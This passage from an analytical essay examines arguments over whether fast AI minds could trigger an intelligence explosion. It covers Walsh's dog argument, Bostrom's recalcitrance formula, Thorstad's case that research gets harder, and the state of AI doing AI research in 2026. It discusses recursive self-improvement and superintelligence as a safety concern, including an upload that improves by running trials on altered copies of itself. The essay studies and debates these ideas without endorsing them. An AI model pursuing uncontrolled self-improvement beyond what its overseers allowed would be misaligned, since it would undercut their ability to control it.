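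But Walsh's own 2016 forecast commits him to the first step. He expected people thinking at ordinary speed to build superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years. If all the remaining work were thinking, human-level minds running 1,000 times faster could do 40 years of it in about 15 days. Some of the work would be building computers and running experiments, so it would take longer. Walsh can still deny that the new machines would go on to improve themselves without end, but he can't use the dog argument to show that fast minds of human quality would be stuck at that quality.

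Chalmers offered some support for the first step. He argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to do it faster. But he acknowledged that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck.

He was more cautious about uploads, because copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy smarter. Uploads could still help indirectly, by working on other kinds of AI at high speed or by trying out changes on copies of themselves.

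For example, an upload could copy itself, alter one feature of the copy, give both versions the same problems and keep whichever does better. At a 1,000-fold speed-up, it could spend a subjective month on each trial and run about 12,000 trials in a calendar year. This would work best for abilities that are easy to test, such as solving mathematics problems. The upload would have more trouble telling whether an altered copy had better judgement, just as Bostrom's programmer had difficulty recognising intelligence. Some changes would also leave the copy confused or in distress, which would be a moral reason not to run the trials.

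Bostrom's formula for the growth of machine intelligence, which Thorstad discusses, makes the difference from the dog clear:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. Making a team of engineers 1,000 times faster multiplies its optimization power by up to 1,000. A pack of dogs contributes no design effort, so its optimization power stays at zero however fast the dogs think. The formula doesn't specify how high recalcitrance is, and Walsh's and Thorstad's better arguments are mostly about its level.

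### Doing a task and getting better at it

Walsh thought one of his strongest arguments was that people confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to improve at it. In *2062* he gave the example of Deep Speech 2, a program by the Chinese company Baidu that learned to transcribe Mandarin better than people can. Getting better at transcription didn't improve the way it learned, so training it again would take just as long. People had to come up with any improvements to the learning method.

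AlphaZero also fits this description. Vinding warns against treating its day of practice as a leap from nothing, since people had spent many years developing the algorithm and decades developing the hardware. AlphaZero used its speed to become extremely good at chess without changing its learning algorithm. In the terms used earlier for the dog, practice changed its state but not its rule f.

This is a good objection to anyone who expects skill at any task to lead to runaway improvement. It is less convincing against Good, because neither program's task was to improve learning algorithms. An AI that did AI research would have that task, so as its skill grew, it would get better at making further improvements.

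Chalmers allowed for this by restating his argument without the word "intelligence". The new version needs only an ability that helps its owner create systems with more of that ability, such as programming. If better programmers can write programs that are better programmers still, programming ability could grow explosively. Other abilities would grow this way only if they were linked to it. Transcribing Mandarin clearly isn't such an ability, and nobody knows whether programming is one to the degree that Chalmers's argument requires.

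Walsh also argued from human experience that it is much easier to improve at one task than to become a better learner in general. IQ scores have risen only slowly over the past century, and learning a second language is as painful for most of us as it ever was. This is true, but people can't change a connection in their brains and then undo the change if it makes things worse. Software designers do the equivalent every day. The slow rise in IQ is therefore better evidence about what education can do than about what a programmer could do with a mind made of software.

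Thorstad used a distinction like Walsh's against Chalmers. To support the proportionality thesis, Chalmers had compared Alan Turing with an average person, writing that a fairly small difference in design ability separated designing a computer from designing nothing important. Thorstad replied that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent systems. If so, making a mind more intelligent may not make it a better designer. He added that one example from the earliest days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, can't show that each gain would keep leading to another as large.

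### The fish that are left

Thorstad argued that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are used up, like fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. He argued that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the people working on them, so AI researchers would face it too.

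A faster mind can search longer for each improvement in the same calendar time. Whether this is enough for an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose the first 10% improvement in a mind takes two years of thought, each later one takes 20% more thought than the one before, and the improved minds are no better at design than the original. The 49 improvements that make a mind 100 times as intelligent would then take about 76,000 subjective years. A designer with a speed-up factor of 1,000 would need 76 calendar years, and one with a factor of a million would need four weeks. If each improvement instead took twice as much thought as the last, even a designer with a factor of a million would need more than a billion years. No one knows which of these rates is closer to the truth.

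The part of Thorstad's case closest to the dog argument concerns how much intelligence has grown with computing power so far. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covered chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved roughly linearly.

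This is much better evidence than an imaginary dog, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Walsh's dog gains nothing from speed, whereas the chess programs kept improving as they got more computing. The equal steps also depend on the rating scale. A lead of 400 points gives a player odds of about 10 to 1, 800 points gives 100 to 1, and 1,200 gives 1,000 to 1, so the odds of winning grow exponentially as the rating rises by equal steps. Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows this way. The odds of beating a fixed opponent at chess do, though that is a very different task from designing a better mind.

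Thorstad argued that an intelligence explosion would need extraordinarily fast growth sustained for a long time, and that nobody has given strong enough reasons to expect one. He did not claim that it is physically impossible. He allowed that falling research productivity may not greatly hinder small advances beyond present knowledge. A fast mind of human quality might therefore design a mind somewhat better than itself and then find further gains much harder.

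That would be enough for Vinge's point about strong superhumanity, which requires only a mind better than ours, not an endless series of them. It might also be enough to justify worry. *Rebooting the singularity*, a recent reply to philosophical critics, separates a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety. Both versions are about rapid progress, so "weak" here does not mean a mind that is only faster than ours.

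### AI research by AI in 2026

By 2026 AI systems were doing some of the work of AI research, and several commentators thought that their main shortcoming was an inability to keep learning. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of AI improving itself, but he compares using current systems to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) likewise describes AI as unable to learn as it works or make itself smarter. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he agrees that the models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. All three describe a limit on quality that running faster would not remove. Unlike Vinge's dog, which can remember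 the day before, Bostrom's recruit would spend a thousand subjective years repeating its first day about 365,000 times, unless it could keep good notes or someone retrained it on what it had done.

None of them tries to measure how much of AI's contribution to research comes from speed and how much from quality. If AI takes over more of a laboratory's work, the models may have become better researchers, or the laboratory may be running more and faster copies of the same ones. Researchers could separate the two by giving one model ten times as long as a more capable model to find a better way of training AI. If the first model found nothing new however long it worked, while the second succeeded quickly, the first would be much like the dog. If the first model eventually succeeded, a faster copy of it could have found the better training method sooner, and speed would have led to some improvement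 in quality.
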